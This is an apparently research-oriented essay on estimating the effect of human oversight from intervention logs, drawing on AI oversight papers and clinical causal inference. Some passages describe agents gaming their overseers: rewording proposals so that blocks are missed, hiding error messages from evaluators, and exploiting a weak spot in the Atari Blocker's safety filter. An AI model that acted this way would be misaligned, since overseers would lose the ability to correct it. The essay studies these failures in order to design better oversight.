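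The choice of log is the same as the choice between proposals and executed actions in the deletion example, where it creates a conflict. Crediting outcomes to proposals gave the agent the correct effect under oversight, but an agent that learns this effect also learns what it gains or loses from the overseer's blocks. If the designers penalise it only for lost work, it has no reason to avoid the blocks, because it benefits when they prevent harm. If they reward it for freeing up storage, each block may reduce its reward and so give it a motive to avoid blocks. Crediting executed actions removes this motive, at least for Q-learning, but with hidden information it also produces the misleading 7.0% for deletion. The conflict doesn't arise in Langlois and Everitt's own model, because the agent sees the full state and the overseer has no other information about the outcome.

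Their proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, which isn't feasible for agents that handle images or text. Later work on robots has gone beyond these toy worlds, but it puts interventions into the reward, which makes the choice of learning rule less important.

### Penalising interventions

In many robot-training methods, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the robot learns to copy the corrections. This works well only if the corrections are good. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that people take over more often when the robot acts badly. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and needs no other reward. The paper's example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last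 moment, whereas a car trained to avoid takeovers should learn not to get into that position.

Luo and colleagues report that their method performed on average two to three times as well as the best copying method on simulated control tasks, and that the advantage grew as the corrections got worse. They also used it on a real robot with a human supervisor.

In this method the agent is meant to avoid interventions, so a learning rule that ignores overrides no longer offers protection. Even a Q-learning agent will try to prevent takeovers if it is penalized for each one. The designers want this as long as the agent prevents takeovers by acting better.

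In the deletion example, the same reward would at first lead the agent to propose archiving, which is safer than deletion and is never blocked, whereas deletion is blocked 26% of the time. But suppose the agent can only vary how it words its deletion proposals, and one wording causes the overseer to miss half the deletions it would otherwise have blocked. Per 1,000 proposals, the overseer now blocks the deletion of 90 in-use folders and 40 unused ones. The agent's penalty falls by half, while the expected harms rise from 126 to 163.

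Luo and colleagues' assumption still holds within the new wording, since the overseer blocks 45% of in-use folders and only 5% of unused ones. It fails when comparing wordings, because the one with fewer blocks is worse. Reinforcement learning constantly involves such comparisons, so the assumption has to hold across every policy the agent might try, including those that change how well the overseer does its job.

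### Rewarding corrections

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) rewards interventions instead of penalizing them, adding a bonus to the robot's ordinary task reward for each step a person controls. The bonus encourages the robot to try what people showed it, without assuming that they showed it the best way.

A simple version of this would teach the robot to provoke corrections. The value of an action includes the discounted value of whatever follows, so a clumsy move that leads to a takeover gets credit for part of the takeover's bonuses. In an invented example, finishing the task gives a reward of 1, each corrected step gives a bonus of 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and a takeover lasts five steps. Along that path, the bonuses add 2.05 to the value of the first corrected step and 1.84 to the value of the move that provoked the takeover, both more than the reward for finishing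 the task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two critics, which are the parts of the system that estimate how valuable actions are. In simplified form, with r for the task reward, they update as follows:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The robot improves its policy using Q_opt, the optimistic critic. But in both lines the value of the future comes from Q_task, which never includes a bonus. The bonus can therefore make a corrected step more attractive without making the step before it more attractive.

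In their simulations, performance with two critics was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while performance with one critic fell as the bonus grew. They also trained a simple agent to cross a 20-by-20 grid with the help of a noisy expert. With a single critic, the bonuses spread to all the squares the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck.

As in virtual Sarsa, a′ in both formulas comes from the robot's own policy, not from the person. Langlois and Everitt's analysis therefore implies that the robot should not learn to count on a rescue either, though Teegavarapu and colleagues do not draw this connection. The separation is probably imperfect in practice, because a neural network spreads the bonus to similar steps, as Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge, and the last step before a takeover may look much like the first step of one.

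### When people take over

Q-OIL's design draws on a study of how people intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. All had experience operating robots remotely. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps of the robot), and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy for each task so that they could compare the robot's action at any moment with a near-optimal one. The robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person took over. The difference was that in the period before a takeover, the robot had stopped making progress or was getting further from completing the task. This held for every participant and every task.

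The pattern is real but leaves a lot unexplained. A model based on recent progress caught 61% of interventions in the test data, compared with 45% for a model based on how bad the current action was. However, only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place (11.4% for the other model). According to the study's description, participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the instruction explains part of the finding.

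If takeovers do follow stalls, the step that RLIF penalises may be no worse than the dozen before it. The algorithm can still propagate the penalty to earlier steps, but it needs data to do so. When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. These were short training runs, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

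Stalls also complicate the confounding problem. A log could record everything the person saw at the moment of the takeover and still omit a cause of it, because the cause lies in earlier steps. Some of those steps also affect the task's outcome, so exchangeability given the current state alone would fail.

The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The deletion example makes the simplifying assumption that every block halves the risk, but with real overseers the naive conclusion that interventions make things worse will sometimes be correct.

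### Changing what the overseer sees

Besides responding to the overseer's decisions, an agent can affect what the overseer knows when making them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task and training fits a reward to their choices. In the paper's model, the AI sees the full state of the world, while the person sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. The person tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return, given that belief. Training treats the choices as if the person had seen everything, so it rewards attempts for how good they look to the person.

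Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs the average return that the person would attribute to it. The difference between them is

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that looks best is not optimal, and the optimal policy does not look best, then the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its J_obs − J is larger. The person must therefore overestimate the first policy more than the second, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation and lesser underestimation overjustification, and prove that at least one of them occurs whenever the state fully determines what the person sees.

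They illustrate both with an AI that installs software and a person who reads the log. If the person is too trusting when the log shows no errors, the AI learns to hide error messages. If the person is too suspicious of a short log, the AI learns to produce long ones that the person would rather not read. Neither requires the AI to intend to mislead, because training favours whatever the person rates highly.

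Lang and colleagues' evaluators compare finished attempts, but a similar problem can arise with an overseer who blocks proposals. Suppose the agent's proposals no longer include the information the overseer relied on to identify folders in use, so the overseer blocks 26% of proposals at random. The table below compares this overseer with the original one and with the one who misses half the cases.

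| Overseer | Blocks per 1,000 | Recorded harm, blocked | Recorded harm, let through | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees which folders are in use | 260 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 12.6% |
| Misses half the cases it would have blocked | 130 | 28.5% | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Can't tell, blocks at random | 260 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 17.4% |

The record in the last row is unbiased, as it is with blocking by lottery. Yet harm has risen from 12.6% to 17.4%, because the same 260 blocks now prevent 26 harms instead of 74. If the quality of the record suddenly improves, it could therefore be a sign that the overseer can no longer see something it used to see.

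If an agent's reward depended on harm, it might correct itself at this point, since the record would show that deletion is twice as dangerous as archiving. But an agent that loses reward only when the overseer blocks it would have no reason to correct itself, and would earn even more reward if the overseer stopped blocking.

Lang and colleagues also ask whether training could account for the person's limited view. If designers knew exactly what the person believes on seeing each log, they could use those beliefs when fitting a reward to the person's choices. In four small tests, this method led to the best policy three times and ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. But some outcomes look identical to the person, and designers can then learn only the average value of those outcomes from the choices, however many comparisons they collect.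 It is also hard to know the person's beliefs exactly, though Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about them do little damage when the choices leave no such ambiguity.

Designers could also base the reward on a model of the person, so that the agent gains nothing by changing the person. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) examines a proposal of this kind for a content recommender. Earlier work had drawn a causal diagram of the system and concluded that it had no incentive to shift its users' opinions. Kenton et al. point out that this conclusion depends on where the model of the user came from. If designers fitted it to data on how past users reacted to recommendations, the recommender's policy still depends on how recommendations change people. The same is presumably true of an agent whose reward comes from a model of the overseer's past blocks.

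They conclude that this casts doubt on incentive analysis based on such diagrams in general, including Langlois and Everitt's, and redraw the diagram for modified actions. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs and experiments do not depend on the diagram.

### Warnings that the overseer ignores

An agent that knows something the overseer doesn't could also say so. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an AI that can either go ahead with a proposal or ask for oversight first. The AI knows whether the proposal is dangerous, and the human knows how much she minds the possible outcomes. She can let the proposal through or stop it, but only if the AI asks. Both want the same outcome, so the AI never has a reason to mislead her.

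Tong's example is a warehouse robot that is about to fetch an item from a high shelf and has detected that a bracket is giving way. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of danger at 30%, so for her the expected value is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would therefore let the robot go ahead, even after a request for oversight if she doesn't treat the request as evidence of danger. Asking would then incur a penalty of 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack comes down.

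If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, one request would be enough for her to stop it. The robot can't be sure that this operator would object to the risk, and in the example it assigns a 50% chance that she would. Asking would still be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 whenever the shelf is unsafe, or 96 on average over all retrievals.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents or from requests she ignored at the time. Until then, the log contains accidents and no interventions. A researcher might conclude that the operator saw no need to intervene, when the robot didn't ask because it expected asking to achieve nothing. Positivity also fails, because nobody ever stops a dangerous retrieval. The robot's expectations about the operator have distorted the log, although neither tried to deceive the other.

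### Adaptation and strategy

In the simulated-oversight experiment, evolution strategies produced behaviour that looks like a plan to deceive the supervisor, although nothing in the algorithm represents a supervisor. The algorithm tried variants of a policy and moved towards those that scored well. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that an agent has a model of its overseer.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, the agent is often the training process rather than the policy it produces. Most trained policies stay the same when circumstances change, much as a thermostat would keep following the same rule if someone replaced the heater with a cooler.

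Their definition suggests a test, although they do not propose it for this purpose. One could change how the overseer responds and see whether the agent's behaviour changes without further training. If it changes only after retraining, the adaptation came from the training process. If it changes as soon as the agent reads that no overseer is on duty, the agent's policy takes account of the overseer in some form. An agent built on a language model could in principle do this, since it can act on what it reads. The test isn't conclusive, because training could also have instilled a habit of reacting to such messages without anything like a plan.

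Evidence from outside toy worlds is limited. Langlois and Everitt mention a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to get past a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators see too little or have too little time. None of these papers, nor the more recent ones on robots and oversight games, documents a deployed agent that learned from its users' corrections to avoid further ones. They also don't measure how reliably current models can tell a test from real use, an ability the deceptive policy in the simulation experiment relied on.

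For anyone analysing the log, adaptation and strategy differ mainly in timing. If only the training process adapts, the policy stays fixed between updates, and designers can analyse the cases from each version of the agent separately. An agent that responds to the overseer directly can change its proposals mid-batch, and designers cannot tell from the logged version number when that happened.

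## Recording the overseer's reasons and weighting by them

The most direct way to deal with hidden information is to record it. If the software in the deletion example had recorded whether somebody was using the folder at each decision, the agent's data would contain every column of the original table. Epidemiologists have well-tested ways to analyse such data, and the arithmetic is the same for an overseer as for a doctor. But the analysis relies on knowing how the overseer decides, and an agent that keeps learning can make that knowledge out of date.

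### Adjustment and weighting

Adjustment compares cases of the same kind and then averages over the kinds, in the proportions in which they occur. With x for the recorded facts of a case,

P(harm | do(delete)) = Σ P(harm | delete, x) P(x)

where the sum runs over all values of x. If x is folder use, this is the calculation that gave the true rate of 20% earlier.

Adjusting in this way becomes impractical when the log holds dozens of facts, because most combinations occur only once. Inverse-propensity weighting needs only one number per case, the probability of the decision the overseer made. It counts a case more heavily the less likely that decision was:

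estimated P(harm | do(delete)) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ / P(let through | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of proposals, the sum runs over those the overseer let through, and Yᵢ is 1 if proposal i led to harm and 0 if it didn't. The formula for blocking is the same, with blocked proposals in place of those let through. According to *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies*, the weights create a pseudo-population in which treatment no longer depends on the measured confounders.

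In the deletion example, the overseer lets through one in-use folder in ten, so each of those counts as ten.

| Folder | Overseer's decision | Expected harms | Chance of this decision | Weight | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | Lets through | 16 | 20 in 200, or 10% | 10 | 160 |
| Unused | Lets through | 36 | 90% | 1.11 | 40 |
| In use | Blocks | 72 | 90% | 1.11 | 80 |
| Unused | Blocks | 2 | 10% | 10 | 20 |

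The weighted harms come to 200 per 1,000 for deletion and 100 per 1,000 for archiving, which match the true rates of 20% and 10%.

If the log doesn't show folder use, every folder gets the same 26% chance of a block. All let-through cases then share one weight and all blocked cases share another, so the estimates remain at 7.0% and 28.5%.

### What a log can and can't hold

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) identifies incompletely recorded reasons for treatment as the core problem of learning from intensive-care records. A hospital can't do much to record the missing reasons, since a doctor's impression may come from a patient's colour or a remark by a nurse. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) advises researchers to check with practitioners that the data include whatever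 guides current practice, and adds that no statistical test can confirm that every confounder is included.

Designers of an oversight system have more control. They can store the screen exactly as the overseer saw it, along with any searches the overseer ran and the time of each. They can also require a reason before a decision takes effect, or restrict the overseer to information that passes through the interface. A human overseer can still always learn something elsewhere that the interface doesn't record. But if the overseer is itself a program, Schulte and Poupart's point about interfaces applies, so a complete log of its inputs, including anything it remembers from earlier cases, leaves no hidden cause of its decisions that could also affect the outcome.

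The log needs the preceding steps as well as the last screen, since people may take over when progress stalls.

An overseer's stated reasons are less reliable than records of what was on their screen and what they searched for. An overseer may block a folder within a second because its name looks familiar, then pick "in use" from a menu because that is the closest option. Or they may look up the folder's status only after blocking it, and the log then records a later discovery as the reason for the decision.

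Weighting needs the same facts about the cases that went through as about the blocked ones, so asking for a reason only when the overseer blocks something isn't enough. Suppose the log marks the 180 blocked in-use folders as in use but leaves the 20 that went through unmarked. Every folder marked "in use" was blocked, and the other 820 look alike in the log. Weighting then gives a 5.8% harm rate for deletion, which is further from the truth than the unweighted 7.0%.

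Logging more variables and weighting by them can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the overseer blocks the deletion of an in-use folder whenever a usage panel is open on the screen, and never when it is closed. If the panel has nothing to do with how dangerous the deletion is, weighting by folder use alone gives the correct 20%. Adding the panel to the propensity model makes the overseer's decisions on in-use folders completely predictable. The 20 deletions that went through then each get a weight of 1, so they no longer represent the blocked ones, and the estimate falls to 5.6%. But if the overseer opens the panel when something else about a proposal looks dangerous, leaving it out causes bias. The designers have to judge which case applies from what they know about the overseer's work. Where reasons remain unlogged, they may have to use proxies for them or put bounds on the error.

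### When the agent changes

An agent can also invalidate propensities that were correct when the designers estimated them. Suppose a new version of the agent words its proposals differently, and the overseer now blocks deletion of only 100 of the 200 in-use folders, plus the same 80 unused ones. The folders have not changed, so deleting them would still cause harm 20% of the time if nobody blocked it.

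The overseer lets through 100 in-use folders, leading to 80 harms, and 720 unused ones, leading to 36. With the old propensities, each in-use folder still counts as ten:

(80 / 0.10 + 36 / 0.90) / 1,000 = 84%

Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases. That gives 840 / 1,800, or 47%, still more than double the true rate. The unweighted rate of 116 in 820, or 14.1%, is closer to the true rate than either weighted estimate.

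An easy way to notice this error is to add up the weights of the let-through cases. With correct propensities, the total should be roughly the number of proposals, but here it is 1,800 for 1,000 proposals. Passing this check doesn't show that the propensities are right, because a log without folder use also passes.

Re-estimating the propensities corrects the error if the log still records the overseer's reasons. The chance that an in-use folder goes through is now 50%, so the estimate becomes (80 / 0.50 + 36 / 0.90) / 1,000, or 20%. But suppose the log took folder use from the agent's descriptions, the new version no longer mentions it, and the overseer learns of it another way. Re-estimation then gives only one propensity for all folders. Deletion appears to cause harm 14.1% of the time and archiving 23.3%, so the agent again wrongly concludes that deletion is safer.

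The designers must also decide how much of the log to use. A short recent window gives up-to-date propensities, but they may be very noisy. A long window mixes cases from before and after a change. That does no harm if only the overseer's behaviour changed, but it can cause bias if the folders also became more or less dangerous.

If the overseer blocks every in-use folder, positivity fails and no weighting helps. With correct, up-to-date propensities, the weight for in-use folders would be 1/0, and there are no cases to apply it to. In practice, the weighted estimate leaves out the in-use folders and comes to 4% for deletion, or 5% with normalised weights. The estimate for archiving is still correct at 10%, because the overseer blocks some folders of each kind.

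A very good overseer causes nearly as much trouble as a perfect one. Suppose two of the 200 in-use folders go through. Each counts as 100, so each one that leads to harm adds ten percentage points to the estimate. Even if the unused folders behave exactly as expected, the estimate will be 4%, 14% or 24%, with probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64%. It is correct on average, but the designers get only one estimate.

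The few exceptions may also be unlike the other cases. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* observes that clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, except when the family has decided to stop. Those patients' outcomes provide little evidence of what would happen to others without treatment. Similarly, an overseer might allow two in-use folders to be deleted because their owners have backups, and the weighting would then treat these two as typical of all 200.

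### A model trained to imitate the overseer

When an overseer's decisions depend on something as complicated as an image, designers have to learn the propensities from examples. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict an overseer's decisions, but used it to replace the overseer rather than to weight a log. Langlois and Everitt's example of an agent that got past a safety filter comes from this experiment.

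The agents learned to play three Atari games, and the researchers defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each block. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, on the recorded situations, proposed actions and blocking decisions. They set its threshold low enough that it should miss hardly any catastrophes, even if it also blocked some safe actions. The Blocker replaced the human overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

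In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't seen in training, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the final Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed. Dying at the right moment in this game lets the player repeat the first level, which earns an unskilled player more points than the second level does. The Blocker stopped the usual way of dying like this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker didn't flag the danger there, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

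The Blocker's score is essentially an estimate of P(block | situation, proposed action), which makes it a propensity model. The score was accurate for the situations the early agent produced. The later agent moved to a situation where the score was wrong, and stayed there because the error increased its reward. Ordinary drift in the data would not tend to move toward situations where a model is wrong.

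If a person had kept overseeing and the designers had used the Blocker's scores as propensities, the error would have been the opposite of the one in the deletion example. The person would have blocked most of the deaths in the corner, but the Blocker's scores would have implied almost no blocks there. The few deaths that went through would have received a weight near 1 when they should have received one many times larger. Designers therefore can't correct for outdated propensities by always shifting the estimate in the same direction.

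Adaptation and mislabeled training frames both contributed to the failure. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and retraining on them reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. The experiment can't separate the effect of the agent's search from that of the bad labels it exploited.

Keeping such a model up to date also gets more expensive as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

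time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours of oversight, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt per 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. The paper suggests that recording explanations along with the blocks might allow a model to learn from fewer examples, but it doesn't test this.

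The log would be useless for weighting even if the Blocker were perfect. Both the person and the Blocker are meant to stop every catastrophic action, so the log contains the outcomes of such actions only when either fails to stop them.

### When one block affects the next proposal

So far we have treated each proposal as independent of the others, but an overseer may react to what the agent did earlier, and the agent may react to an earlier block. Epidemiologists call the clinical version of this problem treatment-confounder feedback. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives an example in which doctors treating HIV decide whether to prescribe the drug zidovudine partly by a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune function. The count also predicts survival, so a fair comparison must take it into account. But earlier doses of zidovudine change the count, so it is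 also part of how the drug works.

A two-step version of the deletion example shows the difficulty. The figures are invented, and the calculations don't come from any source. In each of 2,000 sessions, the agent proposes to delete two folders. The first deletion is always harmless, and the overseer blocks it at random half the time. If the first deletion goes through, the agent takes more risks, and its second proposal is to delete an in-use folder 60% of the time, compared with 20% after a block. The overseer treats the second proposal as in the original example, blocking 90% of deletions of in-use folders and 10% of deletions of unused ones. The chances of harm are also the same as in that example.

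| First folder | Second folder | Harm in the record | Harm if every session went this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | Let through | 66 of 420 = 15.7% | 50% |
| Let through | Blocked | 217 of 580 = 37.4% | 25% |
| Blocked | Let through | 52 of 740 = 7.0% | 20% |
| Blocked | Blocked | 74 of 260 = 28.5% | 10% |

The raw record is wrong in every row, and ordinary adjustment for whether the second folder is in use also fails. Blocking the first deletion makes the agent choose safer folders, which cuts harm from 50% to 20% when the second deletion goes through. Adjustment hides this effect. Deleting an in-use folder causes harm 80% of the time whether or not the first deletion was blocked, so after adjustment the block appears to make no difference.

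*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes a second problem with holding such a variable fixed, known as collider bias. Suppose some shared drives are badly organised, which makes the agent more likely to pick a folder that is in use and makes any loss harder to undo. Among sessions where the second folder was in use, those that began with a block would more often involve a disorganised drive, since the agent was being careful after the block. The first block would then appear to cause harm that actually came from the drive's poor organisation.

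The epidemiologist James Robins developed a family of techniques called the g-methods for feedback of this kind. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* cites his group's study of whether treatment to prevent a form of pneumonia helped AIDS patients, whose treatment changed over time, live longer.

The g-formula follows the sequence forward and averages over what each decision leads to. With a₁ and a₂ for the two decisions and u for whether the second folder is in use,

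P(harm | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(u | a₁) P(harm | a₁, u, a₂)

If the overseer lets both through, this is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50. The formula predicts harm from folder use, and folder use varies with the first decision, as it would in reality. If the overseer had based the first decision on something relevant to harm, the formula would need to include that too.

A marginal structural model describes the average outcome under each sequence of decisions, and analysts usually fit it by weighting. Each session's weight is the inverse of the probability of its whole sequence:

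weight = 1 / [P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, u)]

A session in which both deletions went through has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 20 if the second folder was in use, and 1 / (0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 2.22 if it was unused. With these weights, the 48 harms in the first group and 18 in the second add up to 1,000 in 2,000 sessions, or 50%.

Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, warn against treating the model and the weighting as the same thing. The two need separate checks because the model can be wrong even when the weighting is correct. *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* uses a simple model in which each decision adds its own fixed effect. In the example, a model of that form fitted to the correctly weighted sessions gives 46% harm with no blocks and 6% with two, but the true figures are 50% and 10%. The model needs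 an extra term because the second block prevents less harm once the first has made the agent careful.

These methods suit an overseer who tightens control after a bad deletion or relaxes it after a run of good ones, because they allow each decision to depend on everything before it. They still require the log to contain the relevant reasons and positivity to hold at every step.

Retraining can change how an agent responds to a block, P(u | a₁), a difficulty that patients don't present. If a new version no longer gets bolder and picks in-use folders 20% of the time whatever happened first, harm without blocks drops from 50% to 20%. The old log is accurate only for the previous version. The g-formula helps because it keeps P(u | a₁) separate from the chances of harm. Designers could measure the new agent's choices from its proposals alone, without allowing any dangerous deletions, and combine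 them with the old harm rates if those still hold.

Training also links sessions that a clinical analysis would treat as independent. A block in one session can change the policy that the agent uses in every later session, on every drive, whereas one patient's dose of zidovudine doesn't change another patient's CD4 count. To learn how blocks affect the agent through training, the designers would need to compare several training runs, because all the sessions from one run count as a single case.

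### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, has become the standard clinical test of learning a sequence of decisions from records. Doctors must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system on 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 more from 128 other hospitals. The system sorted each four-hour stretch of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and chose among 25 dose combinations. It gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if not.

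The AI Clinician's policy had an estimated median value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the policy's recommendations. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

The estimates of 84.5 and 56.9 came from weighted importance sampling, which is inverse-propensity weighting with normalised weights, extended to whole sequences. With π_e for the policy under evaluation and π_b for the doctors' behaviour, a patient's weight is the product over all steps of

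π_e(action | state) / π_b(action | state)

If the new policy recommends a single action at each step, the product is zero for any patient whose doctor chose a different action even once. If doctors chose the recommended action half the time at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would match over 13 steps, the average length of stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors for most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues had built. They argued that the weighting ignored difficult cases, because when a policy departs from what doctors did for very sick patients, those patients' deaths don't lower its score. They also objected to summarizing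 the data in four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, prompt a doctor to give vasopressors and recover, all within one step. The summary might then show a patient with normal pressure receiving a drug for low pressure, so the reason for the treatment is lost even though the monitor recorded it.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the zero-drug policy's score was misleading because it rested only on the healthiest patients. But they denied that their own policy's score was misleading for the same reason. If it were, they argued, the policy would mostly have recommended no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also restricted the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states more than 5%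 of patients had received the recommended treatment. They objected, with some justification, that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They also stressed that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

Their reply shows that the AI Clinician wasn't simply a zero-drug policy, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were comparable to those whose treatment didn't. The zero-drug result is the same positivity failure as in the deletion example. If an overseer blocks every dangerous deletion, only deletions of unused folders go through, so the harm rate estimated from the log for a policy of never blocking is 5%. Normalising the weights makes that estimate look plausible and hides how few cases it is based on.

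Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already documented such problems in similar policies trained on the same intensive-care database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and their stays were unusually short. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action matched only 167. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because many of those patients in the data had died after aggressive treatment and almost none had gone without it. Gottesman and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest near the recommended dose even when the policy recommended random doses or no treatment at all. Most of this pattern arises because sicker patients get larger doses. The lower mortality among patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's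 recommendations is therefore weak evidence for those recommendations.

Later work has used more careful methods, but the basic weakness remains. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, and used one-hour steps. In records from 227 hospitals outside the system where they trained it, their rule would have started the drug in 87% of patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) in an analysis that weighted each hourly decision by its inverse propensity. The researchers also checked for effects that shouldn't exist, such as an effect on whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks. But the data left out the source of the infection and how soon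 doctors brought it under control, either of which could affect both the treatment and the outcome. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, show that a good overall score can hide worse results for some patients. Using weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients, they estimated that their AI system's recommendations were 2.97 points better than the doctors' decisions. For patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, they estimated that the recommendations were 2.98 points worse. That deficit was not statistically significant,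 but the drop relative to other patients was.

They then gave 228 physicians written cases chosen for their complexity, randomly assigned them to different forms of advice, and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Always following the system's single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation and decided for themselves chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, often by slightly adjusting poor advice. Physicians without advice did so 47.1% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. The ratings reflect expert opinion about six cases, not patients' survival. Still, the gap between 31.8% and 56.3% is a clinical parallel to the difference between a proposal's effect without oversight and its effect with oversight. A weighted score for the recommendations alone estimates only the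 effect without oversight.

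## Randomising interventions and replaying saved situations

Weighting relies on an estimate of how the overseer decides. Designers can do without this estimate by making some of the decisions at random. If a coin toss determines whether a deletion goes through, the propensity is 50% for every folder, whatever the overseer knows.

Suppose a coin decides 100 of the proposals in the deletion example. About 50 folders go to the archive, and the agent deletes the other 50. Each group should contain about ten in-use folders, because the coin has no connection with who is using what. The archived group then produces 10 × 40% + 40 × 2.5% = 5 harms and the deleted group 10 × 80% + 40 × 5% = 10. These are rates of 10% and 20%, the true ones. In Pearl's notation,

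P(harm | coin blocks) = P(harm | do(blocked))

The coin toss removes the influence of facts that nobody recorded as well as those the overseer was watching. In a single trial the two groups will still differ somewhat by chance, and the standard error measures how much such differences typically shift the estimate.

The overseer has to accept the result of the toss. If they can overrule it when a folder looks too dangerous, hidden information again influences which folders the agent deletes. Designers could still compare folders by the result of the toss, as in an intention-to-treat analysis, but each overruled toss would reduce the difference between the groups.

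### Experiments in medicine

Medical researchers can also run experiments, and these can involve more than the single random assignment used in the DIG trial. In a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART), patients go through several stages of treatment. *Recent innovations in adaptive trial designs* explains that researchers randomise patients again when they switch treatment, so later comparisons keep the causal properties of a randomised trial. Similarly, tossing a coin at both steps of the two-folder sessions would give the four true harm rates without any weighting.

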